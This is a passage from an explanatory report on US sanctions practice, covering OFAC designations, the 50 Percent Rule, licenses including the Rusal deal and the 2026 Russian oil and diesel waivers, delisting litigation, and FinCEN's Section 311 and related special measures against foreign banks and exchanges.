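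OFAC doesn't handle the payments or hold the frozen money, and it can't itself stop a transfer at the New York bank. It may first learn of a particular frozen account from the bank's report, which can arrive up to two weeks after the freeze.

OFAC would need a far larger staff to do the banks' work of checking payments. *Economic Sanctions* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives OFAC's authorized strength in 2019 as 261 full-time posts. If 261 people had done nothing but check the payments that CHIPS settled in 2025, each would have had about 2,400 a day, not counting Fedwire transfers. OFAC also struggled to fill its posts, even as its budget rose by 58 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2019. Between 6 and 26 percent of its positions were vacant, which it blamed on slow security clearances and competition from other agencies and private employers.

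An office of this size can still produce designations in bulk. In 2025 it listed more than 450 companies and vessels in Iran's oil trade, according to Paul Weiss, a law firm that surveys sanctions each year. The first Prince Group round brings the total from these two campaigns to about 600. According to Steptoe, the Treasury also claims nearly 40 actions against more than 500 cartel targets between the start of 2025 and November 2026. OFAC investigates each new name once, and thousands of banks and companies then have to keep paying to search for it.

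### Companies that no list names

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is automatically blocked if blocked persons own a combined 50 percent or more of it, including shares they hold through other blocked companies. OFAC doesn't try to list every company blocked this way.

Suppose OFAC has listed two business partners, Tan and Vann, but none of their companies.

| Company | Owners | Share that counts | Is it blocked? |
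|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Holdings | Tan 30%, Vann 25%, outsiders 45% | 30 + 25 = 55% | Yes |
| Coast Shipping | Harbor Holdings 50%, outsiders 50% | 50% | Yes |
| River Trading | Harbor Holdings 35%, Tan 15%, outsiders 50% | 35 + 15 = 50% | Yes |
| Delta Foods | Tan 40%, outsiders 60% | 40% | No |
| Delta Storage | Delta Foods 100% | 0% | No |

Neither partner has a majority of Harbor Holdings, but together they own 55 percent, so Harbor is blocked. Harbor owns half of Coast Shipping, which gives the partners an economic stake of only 27.5 percent. The rule doesn't multiply the percentages, though. Because Harbor is blocked, its whole stake counts, and Coast Shipping is frozen too. Under the same rule, none of Tan's 40 percent economic stake in Delta Storage counts, because he holds it through a company that isn't blocked, so Delta Storage isn't frozen.

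This makes the rule easier to apply, since a bank can work through a chain of companies one link at a time, but also easier to avoid. The rule considers ownership, not control, so Tan could run Delta Foods day to day without causing it to be blocked. To block the company, OFAC would have to designate it by name, which orders like the one used against the Prince Group allow.

Prince Bank, the group's Cambodian bank, had two shareholders when OFAC acted, Chen Zhi and Guy Chhay. OFAC designated both men, so the rule would have blocked the bank however they had divided the shares. OFAC still listed the bank by name, which was sensible because screening programs search for names, while someone has to research a company's owners in registers that may be incomplete or closed to the public. OFAC's *Prince Group Transnational Criminal Organization (TCO)* (2025) charts the links of control and shareholding,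 which saves banks some of that research.

### Aliases and stand-ins

OFAC doesn't always have the right name either. In October 2025 it listed Chen Xiao'er, a director of the resort company in Palau. Eight months later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* identified that name as an alias of Hu Xiaowei, by some accounts the Prince Group's second-in-command. Hu had been legally blocked since October, but a bank that screened the name Hu Xiaowei had nothing to match it with unless it also had a passport number or some other detail from the first entry.

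The June 2026 round listed nine people and 26 entities, including two Hong Kong asset management firms that Hu owned through a British Virgin Islands company. If he already owned at least half of each firm in October 2025, the 50 Percent Rule had blocked them since then, even though neither was on a list. The Treasury says one of the firms received millions of dollars traceable to victims of cryptocurrency scams.

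On November 5, 2026, OFAC listed another four people and 41 companies. The Tribune's *US targets offshore network behind alleged scams* reports that OFAC accuses them of hiding who owned companies and transferring property for executives already under sanctions. One of the four is the wife of Chen Bo, whom OFAC had listed in June and who is a director of several Prince Group companies. According to *Mỹ mở rộng trừng phạt mạng lưới doanh nghiệp*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, the Treasury says that she and an associate held businesses and real estate in Japan and Cambodia for him. If a company's register shows the wife as owner, a bank that relies on the register will count her husband's share as zero.

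American sanctions do not legally bind a land registry in Japan or a bank in Phnom Penh, but other countries can act under their own laws, and some have. Britain sanctioned Chen and his main associates on the same day as the United States. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, and its government has announced freezes on nearly $1 billion of assets, as Báo Gia Lai also reports. The U.S. Treasury estimates that property worth billions of dollars has been frozen or seized worldwide. It credits its own designation with starting this, but Britain and the United States had coordinated from the beginning, and US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Chen on the same day, so the designation was not the only cause.

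### Lists that stop short of a freeze

Blocking a large company or bank can hurt many people who deal with it, so OFAC keeps other lists with milder consequences. The Treasury Office of Inspector General describes the list for Russian industries as one of the first of these "less than blocking" lists and says its success led to similar measures in other programs.

| List | What it requires of US persons | Does it freeze property? |
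|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Freeze the listed person's property and refuse dealings | Yes |
| Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List | Refuse certain dealings with companies in parts of the Russian economy, such as lending beyond a short term | No |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Refuse to buy or sell the companies' publicly traded securities | No |
| List of foreign banks subject to correspondent account sanctions (CAPTA List) | Banks must close the listed bank's correspondent accounts, or keep them only under strict conditions | No |

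The CAPTA List matters most to the dollar system. A foreign bank on it may still own buildings or bonds in the United States, but it loses all or part of its route for dollar payments through New York, and its customers lose that route too.

OFAC imposed both the milder and the more severe sanction on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in 2022. On February 24, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it gave US banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts and told them to reject its payments after that. This gave Sberbank time to move its balances and gave customers with payments under way time to make other arrangements. On April 6 OFAC blocked Sberbank, which meant that US banks had to freeze its money from then on instead of rejecting its payments.

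The Treasury can also use the list for secondary sanctions. In 2012 it barred Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank, from holding correspondent accounts in the United States because Kunlun had provided services to Iranian banks.

### Getting off the list

A listed person can petition OFAC for removal. The petitioner may argue that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed, or may propose a remedy, such as resigning from a blocked company's board. OFAC can ask the petitioner questions and has no fixed deadline for deciding. It does remove names from the list, as it did in March 2026 with the oil tanker Kiara M and the company that owned it.

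In February 2026 OFAC announced an online Sanctions Reconsideration Portal to collect these petitions. According to PolicyRisk, OFAC expects about 300 petitioners a year to spend an average of three hours each on the form. The portal is voluntary and free to use. It may speed up the paperwork, but it doesn't change the test for removal or let petitioners see more of the evidence against them.

Kamaluddin Nabizada's case shows how long the process can take. OFAC listed him in May 2022 for helping the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, sell oil. He petitioned OFAC that October and had already sued by the time it refused 17 months later. He lost the suit in August 2026, in a decision reproduced as Law.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026).

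In cases like this, a court asks whether OFAC considered the relevant factors, gave a rational explanation and had substantial evidence. It may not replace OFAC's judgment with its own, so the judge, Amir Ali, did not decide for himself whether Nabizada had helped sell the oil. Judges are especially cautious where national security and foreign policy are involved.

Much of the evidence was classified. Nabizada disputed several statements in a Treasury press release, including that he had been an Afghan diplomat in Moscow and had taken part in a bank fraud. The government answered that it had designated him for the oil sales, not for anything in those statements. Nabizada knew of the oil accusation and denied it, but he couldn't see the classified evidence for it. He therefore spent much of his effort on points that didn't affect the result.

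Nabizada's lawyers asked for a fuller unclassified summary, or for permission to show the file to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government replied that it could release nothing more without serious damage to national security, and that IEEPA lets a judge read the secret file alone. Ali read the file, agreed that releasing more would be dangerous, and found that the evidence supported OFAC. He also held that the government had given Nabizada enough notice by disclosing the unclassified record and the reason for his listing.

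The appeals court whose rulings bind Ali had already acknowledged the problem. Pillard (2018), in *Abdul Waked Fares, et al v. John Smith, et al*, called the effect of a designation "dire" and considered the risk of error "especially high" when the government withholds evidence. But she wrote that reliance on secret evidence doesn't by itself violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A judge who reads the file can tell if the government has no evidence or if its evidence doesn't fit its explanation, but is much less likely to discover that a witness had a grudge or that an informant confused two men, because only the listed person may know that, and he hasn't seen the file.

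The ACLU's briefing *The “Specially-Designated Global Terrorist” Designation Scheme and its Constitutional Flaws* objects that the terrorism criteria are vague and that the scheme has no evidentiary standard. The second objection is overstated, since OFAC's investigators must show reason to believe that a person meets the criteria, and courts require substantial evidence. But both standards are low, and they protect a listed person less when he can't respond to the evidence.

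Americans have somewhat stronger rights than foreigners. Courts have often left undecided whether foreigners are entitled to due process. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled for a charity incorporated in Oregon on its claim under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. The court also revived a free speech claim, but it still upheld the charity's designation.

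## How licenses adjust and lift the pressure

When OFAC designates a large company, it usually blocks more business than the government wants. A shipping line may have crews at sea and customers who have paid for cargoes still on the water. An executive order drafted in a few days can't provide for every such case. Section 1702 of IEEPA lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and OFAC uses licenses to permit transactions that its rules forbid.

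Licenses also help the government bargain with the owners of frozen property. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat works only if its target believes that giving in will prevent the harm.

### Permissions and advice

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General license | Anyone who meets its conditions, without applying | Makes a class of transactions lawful |
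| Specific license | The applicant, for the deal described | Makes that deal lawful |
| Published guidance | Anyone who reads it | Explains how OFAC interprets its rules and licenses |
| Statement of licensing policy | People who apply later | Announces how OFAC will treat a kind of application |

Only the first two lift a prohibition. A bank that relies on guidance still needs a license or an exemption, and an applicant under a favorable licensing policy still needs OFAC to approve the application.

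General licenses can be very narrow. In September 2026 OFAC designated Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank, and gave the bank's customers 15 days to end their dealings with it. OFAC's *General License CC* (2026) covered only transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to that wind-down, and any payment to the bank had to go into a blocked account in the United States. A customer who owed Golden Global $1 million could therefore pay the debt, but the bank couldn't spend the money.

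### A specific license, from application to answer

Suppose an American company wants to sell a medical device to a hospital in Tehran, and no general license covers the device. The company applies for a license through OFAC's online portal, describing the device, the buyer and the banks that will handle the payment.

OFAC shows applicants one of ten statuses. An application starts as "Received" and becomes "Pending with Applicant" if the company needs to supply missing facts. It may also wait for other agencies, other parts of the Treasury or OFAC's own managers. OFAC can then approve or deny it, return it without action, issue guidance or close the case. Guidance can favor the company, for instance if OFAC says that a general license already covers the sale.

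OFAC's *Report of Licensing Activities* gives figures for exports of food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, which have their own licensing regime under a law passed in 2000. From October to December 2025, OFAC received 13 applications and made 13 determinations. It issued four licenses, returned four applications without action, sent two letters about general licenses and denied none. OFAC doesn't break down the other three determinations in the report.

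The four licenses and 13 applications cover different sets of cases, so they don't give an approval rate. OFAC issued one license for medicine in a quarter when nobody applied for one, so that application must have been waiting since at least September. OFAC also denied no applications, but this is less generous than it looks, because an applicant whose papers are returned without action still can't make the sale.

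Much of this work is information processing. A clerk or a computer program can check that the form is complete, screen the hospital and its bank against the SDN List, and compare the device with the general licenses. Deciding whether the sale serves American policy takes judgment, though analysis can inform it. The approval is a promise that the government won't punish the company, or the bank that takes its payment, for a sale the embargo forbids. Only an official with power over the prohibition can make that promise. If an intruder changed the status in the portal to "Approved", the bank might release the money, but the sale would still be illegal.

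### Rusal and En+, April 2018 to January 2019

On April 6, 2018, OFAC designated Oleg Deripaska, a Russian industrialist, for acting on behalf of a senior Russian official and operating in Russia's energy sector. It also designated companies he owned or controlled, including the holding company En+ and the aluminum producer Rusal. En+ held about 48 percent of Rusal, just under the 50 Percent Rule's threshold, so OFAC listed Rusal by name.

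Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminum. On the first trading day after the sanctions, its shares lost half their value in Hong Kong, and the company warned that it might default on some of its debts. The London Metal Exchange restricted deliveries of Rusal's metal. Within two weeks the price of aluminum rose from about $2,000 a ton to a peak above $2,700. Rusal also owned a refinery in Ireland that supplied European smelters with alumina, the raw material for aluminum, so the sanctions threatened factories in allied countries.

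OFAC had issued two licenses with the designations, but they only helped people end their dealings with the designated companies. On April 23 it issued a third, which let Rusal's customers and suppliers continue existing contracts for six months. The price of aluminum fell about 7 percent that day.

| License | Original period | What it allowed | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL 12 | April 6 to June 5 | Winding down contracts with the listed companies, with payments to them going into blocked accounts | Two months for business partners to leave |
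| GL 13 | April 6 to May 7 | Selling shares and debt of En+, Rusal and a third company to non-Americans | A way out for American investors |
| GL 14 | April 23 to October 23 | Maintaining or winding down existing business with Rusal | Supplies for smelters and factories, and time to negotiate |
| GL 16 | June 4 to October 23 | The same for En+ and its power company, EuroSibEnergo | Time to restructure the parent company |

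American licenses protect people subject to American rules, but many of Rusal's customers were foreign and feared secondary sanctions. OFAC therefore published guidance saying it wouldn't sanction foreigners for doing what GL 14 allowed Americans to do. In September it added that existing customers could sign new contracts in line with their past purchases. Without that assurance, Rusal might have lost its sales for 2019 while its license was still in force.

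The Treasury said the way to get relief was for Deripaska to give up control. En+ announced in late April that he had agreed in principle to reduce his stake below 50 percent, and he left the boards of both companies in May. Working out the details took months, and OFAC extended GL 14 and GL 16 five times, by a week to a month each time. Because each extension was short, the Treasury could let the companies keep operating without giving up its power to stop them.

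Under the final terms, Deripaska's stake in En+ fell from about 70 percent to no more than 44.95 percent, and he could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. Independent directors took a majority of the En+ board seats, and the companies agreed to audits and regular reporting to OFAC. Deripaska stayed on the SDN List and could not receive cash from the transfer of his shares.

The Treasury sent the plan to Congress on December 19, 2018, for a 30-day review that a 2017 sanctions law requires. The House voted 362 to 53 to block the delisting, but opponents in the Senate got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed to move ahead. OFAC removed En+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo from the list on January 27, 2019, one day before the last licenses expired.

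The Treasury won a verifiable change of control, but market pressure had forced it to soften the sanctions after 17 days. The New York Times reported in January 2019, citing a confidential document, that Deripaska and his allies would together keep a majority of En+ and that the deal would relieve him of large debts. The voting limits answer part of this criticism, since owning shares doesn't give him control if independent trustees vote them. But the limits don't make the deal costly for him if it also paid off his loans.

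OFAC is trying a similar approach with Lukoil, a Russian oil company it sanctioned in October 2025. OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Russia-related General License* (2026) lets buyers negotiate contingent contracts for Lukoil's international business and keep that business running in the meantime.

### Russian oil in 2026

The war with Iran disrupted oil supplies in early 2026, and the Treasury loosened its sanctions on Russian oil to ease the shortage. General License 134, issued on March 12, allowed the sale and delivery of Russian crude oil and petroleum products until April 11 (Cleary Trade Watch, *OFAC Issues Temporary Reprieve for Certain Russian-Origin Crude Oil Shipments*, 2026). It covered only cargoes loaded by March 12, so in principle it released oil at sea without encouraging Russia to ship more.

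The renewals weakened that limit. The Treasury issued three licenses of about 30 days each and let them lapse for several days before each renewal, according to S&P Global's *US lets Russian oil sanctions waiver expire amid Iran deal* (2026). A buyer could lawfully take delivery of a cargo on April 10 but had no license to do so on April 14. The second license came on April 17, days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out an extension, according to Associated Press' *U.S. extends waiver on Russian oil sanctions to ease Iran war shortages* (2026). It moved the loading deadline to April 17, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Issues General License No. 134C*. A trader who had loaded a cargo without permission in late March could now sell it, and others could reasonably expect this to happen again.

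Russia's crude exports rose from 4.9 million barrels a day in February to 6 million in May, according to S&P Global. The licenses probably helped, but the war had also made buyers more eager for oil from anywhere. The last of the three licenses expired on June 17.

On October 9, after a call between Trump and Vladimir Putin, OFAC issued General License 135 for Russian diesel. It runs until April 7, 2027, and expressly allows imports into the United States.

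| | GL 134, as first issued | GL 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Crude oil and petroleum products loaded by a set date | Diesel, with no loading date |
| Connection required | "Ordinarily incident and necessary" to the sale, delivery or offloading | "Related to" the sale, delivery, offloading or importation |
| Sanctions it lifts | Those in Russia, Iran, terrorism and weapons programs | Those in two sets of Russia regulations |

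The new license is broader in most respects but narrower in one. Mondaq's *OFAC Issues General License 135 Authorizing Transactions Involving Russian-Origin Diesel Fuel* warns that transactions with a company blocked under both a Russia program and an Iran program are still prohibited. A bank asked to pay for a diesel cargo therefore has to check which sanctions programs each party is blocked under. The license also forbids debits to accounts that Russia's central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund holds at US banks.

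### Whether Congress had to review the diesel license

GL 135 lifts prohibitions in OFAC's regulations, but Congress had separately banned imports of Russian energy in 2022. Fischler, in *Senators blast Trump’s import of Russian diesel as illegal*, reports that the President may lift that ban, after consulting Congress, if Russia has withdrawn from Ukraine, has recognized its right to independence and poses no immediate threat to any NATO member. GL 135 doesn't mention this law, and a bipartisan group of senators argued that the license directly contradicted it.

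Lawmakers also raised the 2017 law under which Congress had reviewed the Rusal deal. Section 216 of that law requires the President to report to Congress, and then wait, before any licensing action that "significantly alters" US foreign policy toward Russia. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), the lawmakers said the administration had not completed this review. Bessent told Fox News that members of Congress were wrong if they claimed that an old bill or the new Russia sanctions act prohibited the deal. His reply addressed the import ban but not the duty to submit the license for review.

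The administration could argue that the license is part of implementing an earlier executive order on the same imports, because the 2022 ban refers to the way the executive branch implements that order. But this argument would let the President end the ban without meeting the conditions Congress set for ending it. On section 216, the administration could point out that GL 135 is temporary and that OFAC has licensed payments for Russian energy since the invasion. But the license followed an agreement between two presidents and opened a trade that had been closed for more than four years, which seems clearly to be a significant change.

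Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a bill on October 16 to nullify the license. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the November 16 issue of Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that any such bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Withdrawing permission from Iran

OFAC can end a general license before its expiration date. In June 2026 it allowed the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil through August 21. OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026) revoked that permission on July 7, 45 days early, and replaced it with a license for winding down deals. A refinery that had agreed in June to buy an August cargo would have had to unwind the purchase. Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* explains that general licenses are discretionary,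 so OFAC can narrow, suspend or revoke them with little notice.

OFAC has also suspended permissions that had stood for years. On August 24, at the start of a wider campaign against Iran, it indefinitely suspended its general licenses for personal remittances, academic exchanges, conferences and sports. On September 8 it did the same for several aviation and shipping permissions, including payments for flying over Iran and emergency repairs. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) gave people 15 days to wind down most of this business.

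People who lost a general license could still apply for a specific one, but on September 10 OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced a "presumption of denial" for Iran applications. It allows exceptions where the law requires otherwise or where, for example, life or environmental safety is at risk.

A woman in Los Angeles who sends her mother in Shiraz $500 a month, for example, needed no permission in July, but by mid-September she needed a specific license. OFAC expected to refuse it unless she could show something like a danger to her mother's life. Exporters of food and medicine probably have a better chance of getting a license, because the exception for legal requirements should cover the 2000 law that governs their trade. The absence of denials in late 2025 is weak evidence of their chances now,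 since those figures predate the policy.

### When banks refuse permitted business

A license removes a prohibition without obliging anyone to do business. Suppose an American exporter has a specific license to sell Iran $40,000 of medical equipment, and its bank earns $50 for receiving the payment. If an analyst costs the bank $60 an hour and takes five hours to check the license, the buyer and every bank along the route, the bank loses $250 on a lawful transaction. It also risks a penalty if the analyst misses something. If the bank refuses the payment, it loses the fee and perhaps a customer, so it can sensibly turn away business that the government wants to allow.

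Opponents of GL 135 made that choice easier. On October 24, six senators and Meeks wrote to port authorities, fuel distributors and the heads of six large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. Business Standard's *US lawmakers warn banks, ports of probe over Russian diesel imports* reports that they urged the recipients not to finance, unload or store the fuel until the administration had met the legal requirements. They told the recipients to preserve their records and warned that any company that knowingly helped with an import could be criminally liable under the customs laws. The lawmakers could not revoke the license or prosecute anyone, but a bank that had read the letter would find it harder to argue later that it had relied on the license in good faith.

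The tanker Agioi Fanendes left the Russian port of Primorsk on October 22 with about 40,000 tons of diesel and headed for New York. It stopped near the East Coast on November 9 and drifted for three weeks before its managers gave it a destination outside the United States, according to MarineLink's *Russian Diesel Tanker Drifts Away From US East Coast* (2026). Experts had predicted that banks would be reluctant to finance such cargoes. Three other tankers had already diverted to Brazil and Egypt, and The Insider's *Last tanker carrying Russian diesel to the U.S. changes destination, resumes voyage* (2026) calls the Agioi Fanendes the last one bound for the country.

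Companies had reasons besides legal doubt not to buy the cargoes. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Plan to Import Russian Diesel Stalls on the High Seas* reports that American refiners already produced more diesel than the country used, and that companies worried about their reputations and about British, European and Swiss bans on Russian fuel. With so little to gain, they had no need to find out whether the President or his critics were right about the law.

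## Section 311 findings that close a foreign bank's dollar accounts

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 311 of the Act lets the Treasury find that a foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern" and then require American banks to close the correspondent accounts they hold for it. This ends the foreign bank's direct route to dollar settlement but doesn't freeze its assets. Other banks will also be wary of a bank that the Treasury has accused of laundering money.

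FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, makes these findings. On August 28, 2026, it made one against the five United Arab Emirates (UAE) branches of Banque Misr, a commercial bank owned by the Egyptian state. FinCEN's notice, *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026), covers the statute's requirements in turn.

### From suspicion to a finding

Section 311, now 31 U.S.C. 5318A (2026 edition), lets the Treasury Secretary act when "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a foreign country, a foreign financial institution, a class of transactions or a type of account is of primary money laundering concern. FinCEN used it against a country, Iran, in 2019. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments* would apply it to a class of transactions. The proposal would bar US banks from keeping an account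 for any foreign bank that used the account to process the casinos' payments.

"Reasonable grounds" is a low standard, much like the "reason to believe" that OFAC's investigators need for a designation. Congress didn't define "primary". The President doesn't have to declare an emergency, and the Treasury doesn't have to show that the foreign bank broke American law.

Before making a finding, the Treasury Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. When the target is a bank, the Treasury Secretary also considers how much criminals, terrorists and weapons proliferators use it to launder money, how much of its business is legitimate, and whether the planned action would guard against financial crime. The Treasury Secretary has delegated all of this work to FinCEN.

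FinCEN reports that 103 companies it suspects of being Iranian fronts moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at the Banque Misr branches between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of that moved in the last 12 months of that period, so the suspected flow had already slowed from roughly $71 million a month to $43 million. The notice describes three of the companies, whose payments total about $62 million, just over 3 percent of the $1.8 billion. Much of the remaining evidence is not public.

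One of the three, Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, moved more than $29 million through the branches between March and July 2025. OFAC didn't designate it until July 2026, so a bank checking the SDN List at the time would not have found its name. A bank can therefore face a finding because of customers that are not yet on any list.

FinCEN must then consult again before choosing a measure, this time with the Federal Reserve's chairman, the other federal banking agencies, the State Department and the regulators of securities, futures and credit unions. It must consider whether other countries are taking similar action, what the measure would cost American firms, whether it would disrupt the payment system or legitimate business, and its effect on national security and foreign policy.

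FinCEN knew of no other country investigating the Banque Misr branches. It expected American banks to do little more than add a name to their screening software. It also saw little danger to the payment system from cutting off the branches, which had about $6 billion in assets and could still do business in other currencies. The Treasury must notify two congressional committees within ten days of acting, but it doesn't need a vote.

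### The five special measures

| Measure | What the Treasury can require of US banks | Example with a suspect bank in Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep records of transactions or report them | Report each payment from the Dubai bank, with the payer and payee |
| 2 | Find the real owners of US accounts that foreigners hold | Find out who owns an offshore company that banks in Miami and trades through the Dubai bank |
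| 3 | Identify the foreign customers who use a payable-through account | Identify each Dubai customer who can write checks on the bank's New York account |
| 4 | Identify the foreign customers whose payments go through a correspondent account | Identify the Dubai trader behind a payment |
| 5 | Refuse correspondent and payable-through accounts, or keep them only on conditions | Close the Dubai bank's New York account |

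A payable-through account is a US account that a foreign bank lets its own customers use directly. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the first four measures extend the panopticon effect and the fifth is a chokepoint.

FinCEN considered the first four special measures for the Banque Misr branches and rejected them. Requiring banks to report every payer's name would mostly have produced the names of front companies, which exist to hide the people behind them. FinCEN also said that it already knew enough about the branches' customers to see the threat, so more reports would burden American banks without stopping the money.

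### Why the fifth measure needs a regulation

The Treasury can impose any of the first four measures by order. It must publish a proposed rule at the same time, and the order lapses after 120 days unless a final rule has replaced it. The statute allows the fifth measure "only by regulation", so FinCEN ordinarily publishes a proposal, invites and considers comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. It must also consult the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Reserve specifically about the fifth measure.

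The text includes no explanation for the difference, but the likely reason is that the fifth measure can end a foreign bank's dollar business, while the first four require some paperwork from American banks. The comment period lets the foreign bank respond formally before the prohibition takes effect.

The process can take months or years. FinCEN published its *Proposal of Special Measure regarding Al-Huda Bank* (2024), which targeted an Iraqi bank, at the end of January and the final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Al-Huda Bank*, in early July. For the Banque Misr branches, FinCEN gave the public 30 days to comment, until October 1. American Banker's *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr* reported that nobody had commented by the day the proposal appeared in the Federal Register.

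### Payments inside another bank's account

The Banque Misr branches have three correspondent accounts at American banks. Closing them would not cut the branches off from New York, because a foreign bank can also reach it through an account at another foreign bank.

Suppose a customer of the Dubai branch owes $3 million to a supplier in Vietnam, and the branch keeps some dollars at a bank in Nairobi. The branch asks the Nairobi bank to pay, and the Nairobi bank sends the order to its own correspondent in New York. The New York bank debits the Nairobi bank's account, though it may never have dealt with the Dubai branch. Bankers call this a nested payment.

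The proposed rule would require American banks to take reasonable steps to avoid processing such payments. If the New York bank knows or has reason to believe that the Nairobi bank serves the Dubai branch, it would have to notify the Nairobi bank not to give the branch access to the Nairobi bank's account in New York. FinCEN's model notice includes a warning that the New York bank may close the account if the Nairobi bank gives the branch access. The New York bank would also have to screen payment orders for the branch's name, which it could do with the software it already uses for OFAC's lists.

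FinCEN expects a bank to catch an order that shows the Dubai branch "on its face", but it doesn't require the Nairobi bank to certify that it has stopped serving the branch. If the Nairobi bank leaves the branch's name out of the order, screening software can't detect it. At a fee of 0.1 percent, the Nairobi bank would earn $3,000 on the payment, but it would risk losing the account on which all its other dollar customers depend. The rule doesn't need to bind the Nairobi bank, because the New York bank can close that account.

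### How a finding differs from a designation

| | SDN designation | Section 311, fifth measure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Usually IEEPA and an executive order that declares or builds on an emergency | A 2001 banking statute, with no emergency |
| Speed | Immediate | After a proposed rule and a final rule |
| What US banks freeze | All the listed person's property that they hold | Nothing; they close the account and the foreign bank keeps its money |
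| Who must act | All US persons | US banks, securities and futures brokers, and mutual funds |
| Review | A petition to OFAC, or a lawsuit | Comments to FinCEN, then a lawsuit against the final rule |

In practice, the fifth measure differs from an OFAC designation mainly in whom it hurts. If OFAC had designated the Banque Misr branches, an American company with a deposit there would have needed a license to withdraw it. Under the fifth measure, the company can still deal with the branches, though it will struggle to do so in dollars.

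Section 311 doesn't create a right to judicial review, but banks have sued under the general law that lets people challenge final decisions by federal agencies. A provision that Congress added in 2003 lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, as it can in cases about designations.

### Faster orders for Russian money and opioids

Congress has since passed two laws that let the Treasury, through FinCEN, issue binding orders without first publishing a proposed rule. Section 9714 of a 2021 defense act covers foreign financial institutions of primary money laundering concern "in connection with Russian illicit finance". A 2024 law, now 21 U.S.C. 2313a, does the same for money laundering connected with illegal opioids.

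Section 9714 allows the Treasury to impose any of the five special measures, including the fifth, by order. It also lets the Treasury prohibit or restrict "certain transmittals of funds" that involve the target. This is useful against cryptocurrency exchanges, which are not banks and may have no correspondent accounts to close. Section 9714 has no 120-day limit and doesn't repeat Section 311's consultations or list of factors.

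FinCEN used a special measure to prohibit transmittals of funds involving PM2BTC, a cryptocurrency exchanger with ties to Russia. RegAlert's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024) lists the order on September 26, 2024, and the order took effect on October 11.

On November 6, 2026, FinCEN ordered American financial institutions to stop transfers involving a much larger target, the Seychelles-incorporated exchange MEXC Global, and attributed at least $16 billion in illicit transactions to it, according to Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026). Daily Pakistan's *Global Crypto Exchange MEXC faces Financial Blockade over Russia, Iran Transactions* reports that, of that sum, nearly $1.5 billion involved the evasion of Russian sanctions and another $1 billion went directly to or from more than 40 Iranian exchanges. MEXC says it follows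 anti-money-laundering rules.

If those figures are right, the Russian part comes to about 9 percent of the total. Section 9714 requires a connection with Russian illicit finance but sets no minimum size for it. FinCEN could therefore use a law about Russia in a campaign against Iran, and apply it to an exchange whose alleged offenses mostly don't involve sanctions on either country.

The order was due to take effect on December 10, but six days earlier FinCEN postponed it to January 9, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026). Other regulators had already acted against MEXC. Dubai's regulator had fined MEXC's operator for serving customers without a license, according to a June entry in VARA's *Enforcement Notices* (2026), and FSA Seychelles' *FSA Takes Enforcement Action Against MX Global Ltd* describes a similar licensing case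 in MEXC's home jurisdiction. Any customers who left after November may have been reacting to these cases as well as to the American order.

FinCEN first used the opioid law in June 2025, against the Mexican banks CIBanco and Intercam and the brokerage Vector. It accused all three of processing payments for drug cartels. According to Crowell & Moring's *Focus on Transnational Cartels Continues*, CIBanco had about $7 billion in assets, and FinCEN linked more than $100 million of the bank's transfers to opioid trafficking.

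American institutions had 21 days from publication to comply, as Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Designates Three Mexican Financial Institutions Under New Section 311* (2025) explains. FinCEN extended the deadline twice, to a total of 112 days. In granting the first extension, it recognized that Mexico's government had taken temporary control of the three firms, according to FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Extends Effective Date of Orders Issued under the Fentanyl Sanctions Act* (2025). The final deadline was October 20, according to Hogan Lovells' *Effective date of FinCEN’s Section 2313a orders against three Mexican financial institutions* (2025), so the owners had lost control of their firms months before any American bank had to stop a payment.

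CIBanco did not recover, and in April 2026 FinCEN amended its order to allow transfers "ordinarily incident and necessary" to Mexico's liquidation of the bank. OFAC uses the same phrase in its wind-down licenses, which serve the same purpose. Without the amendment, the ban could have prevented the liquidators from collecting dollars that the bank's creditors needed.

### What a proposal can do before it becomes law

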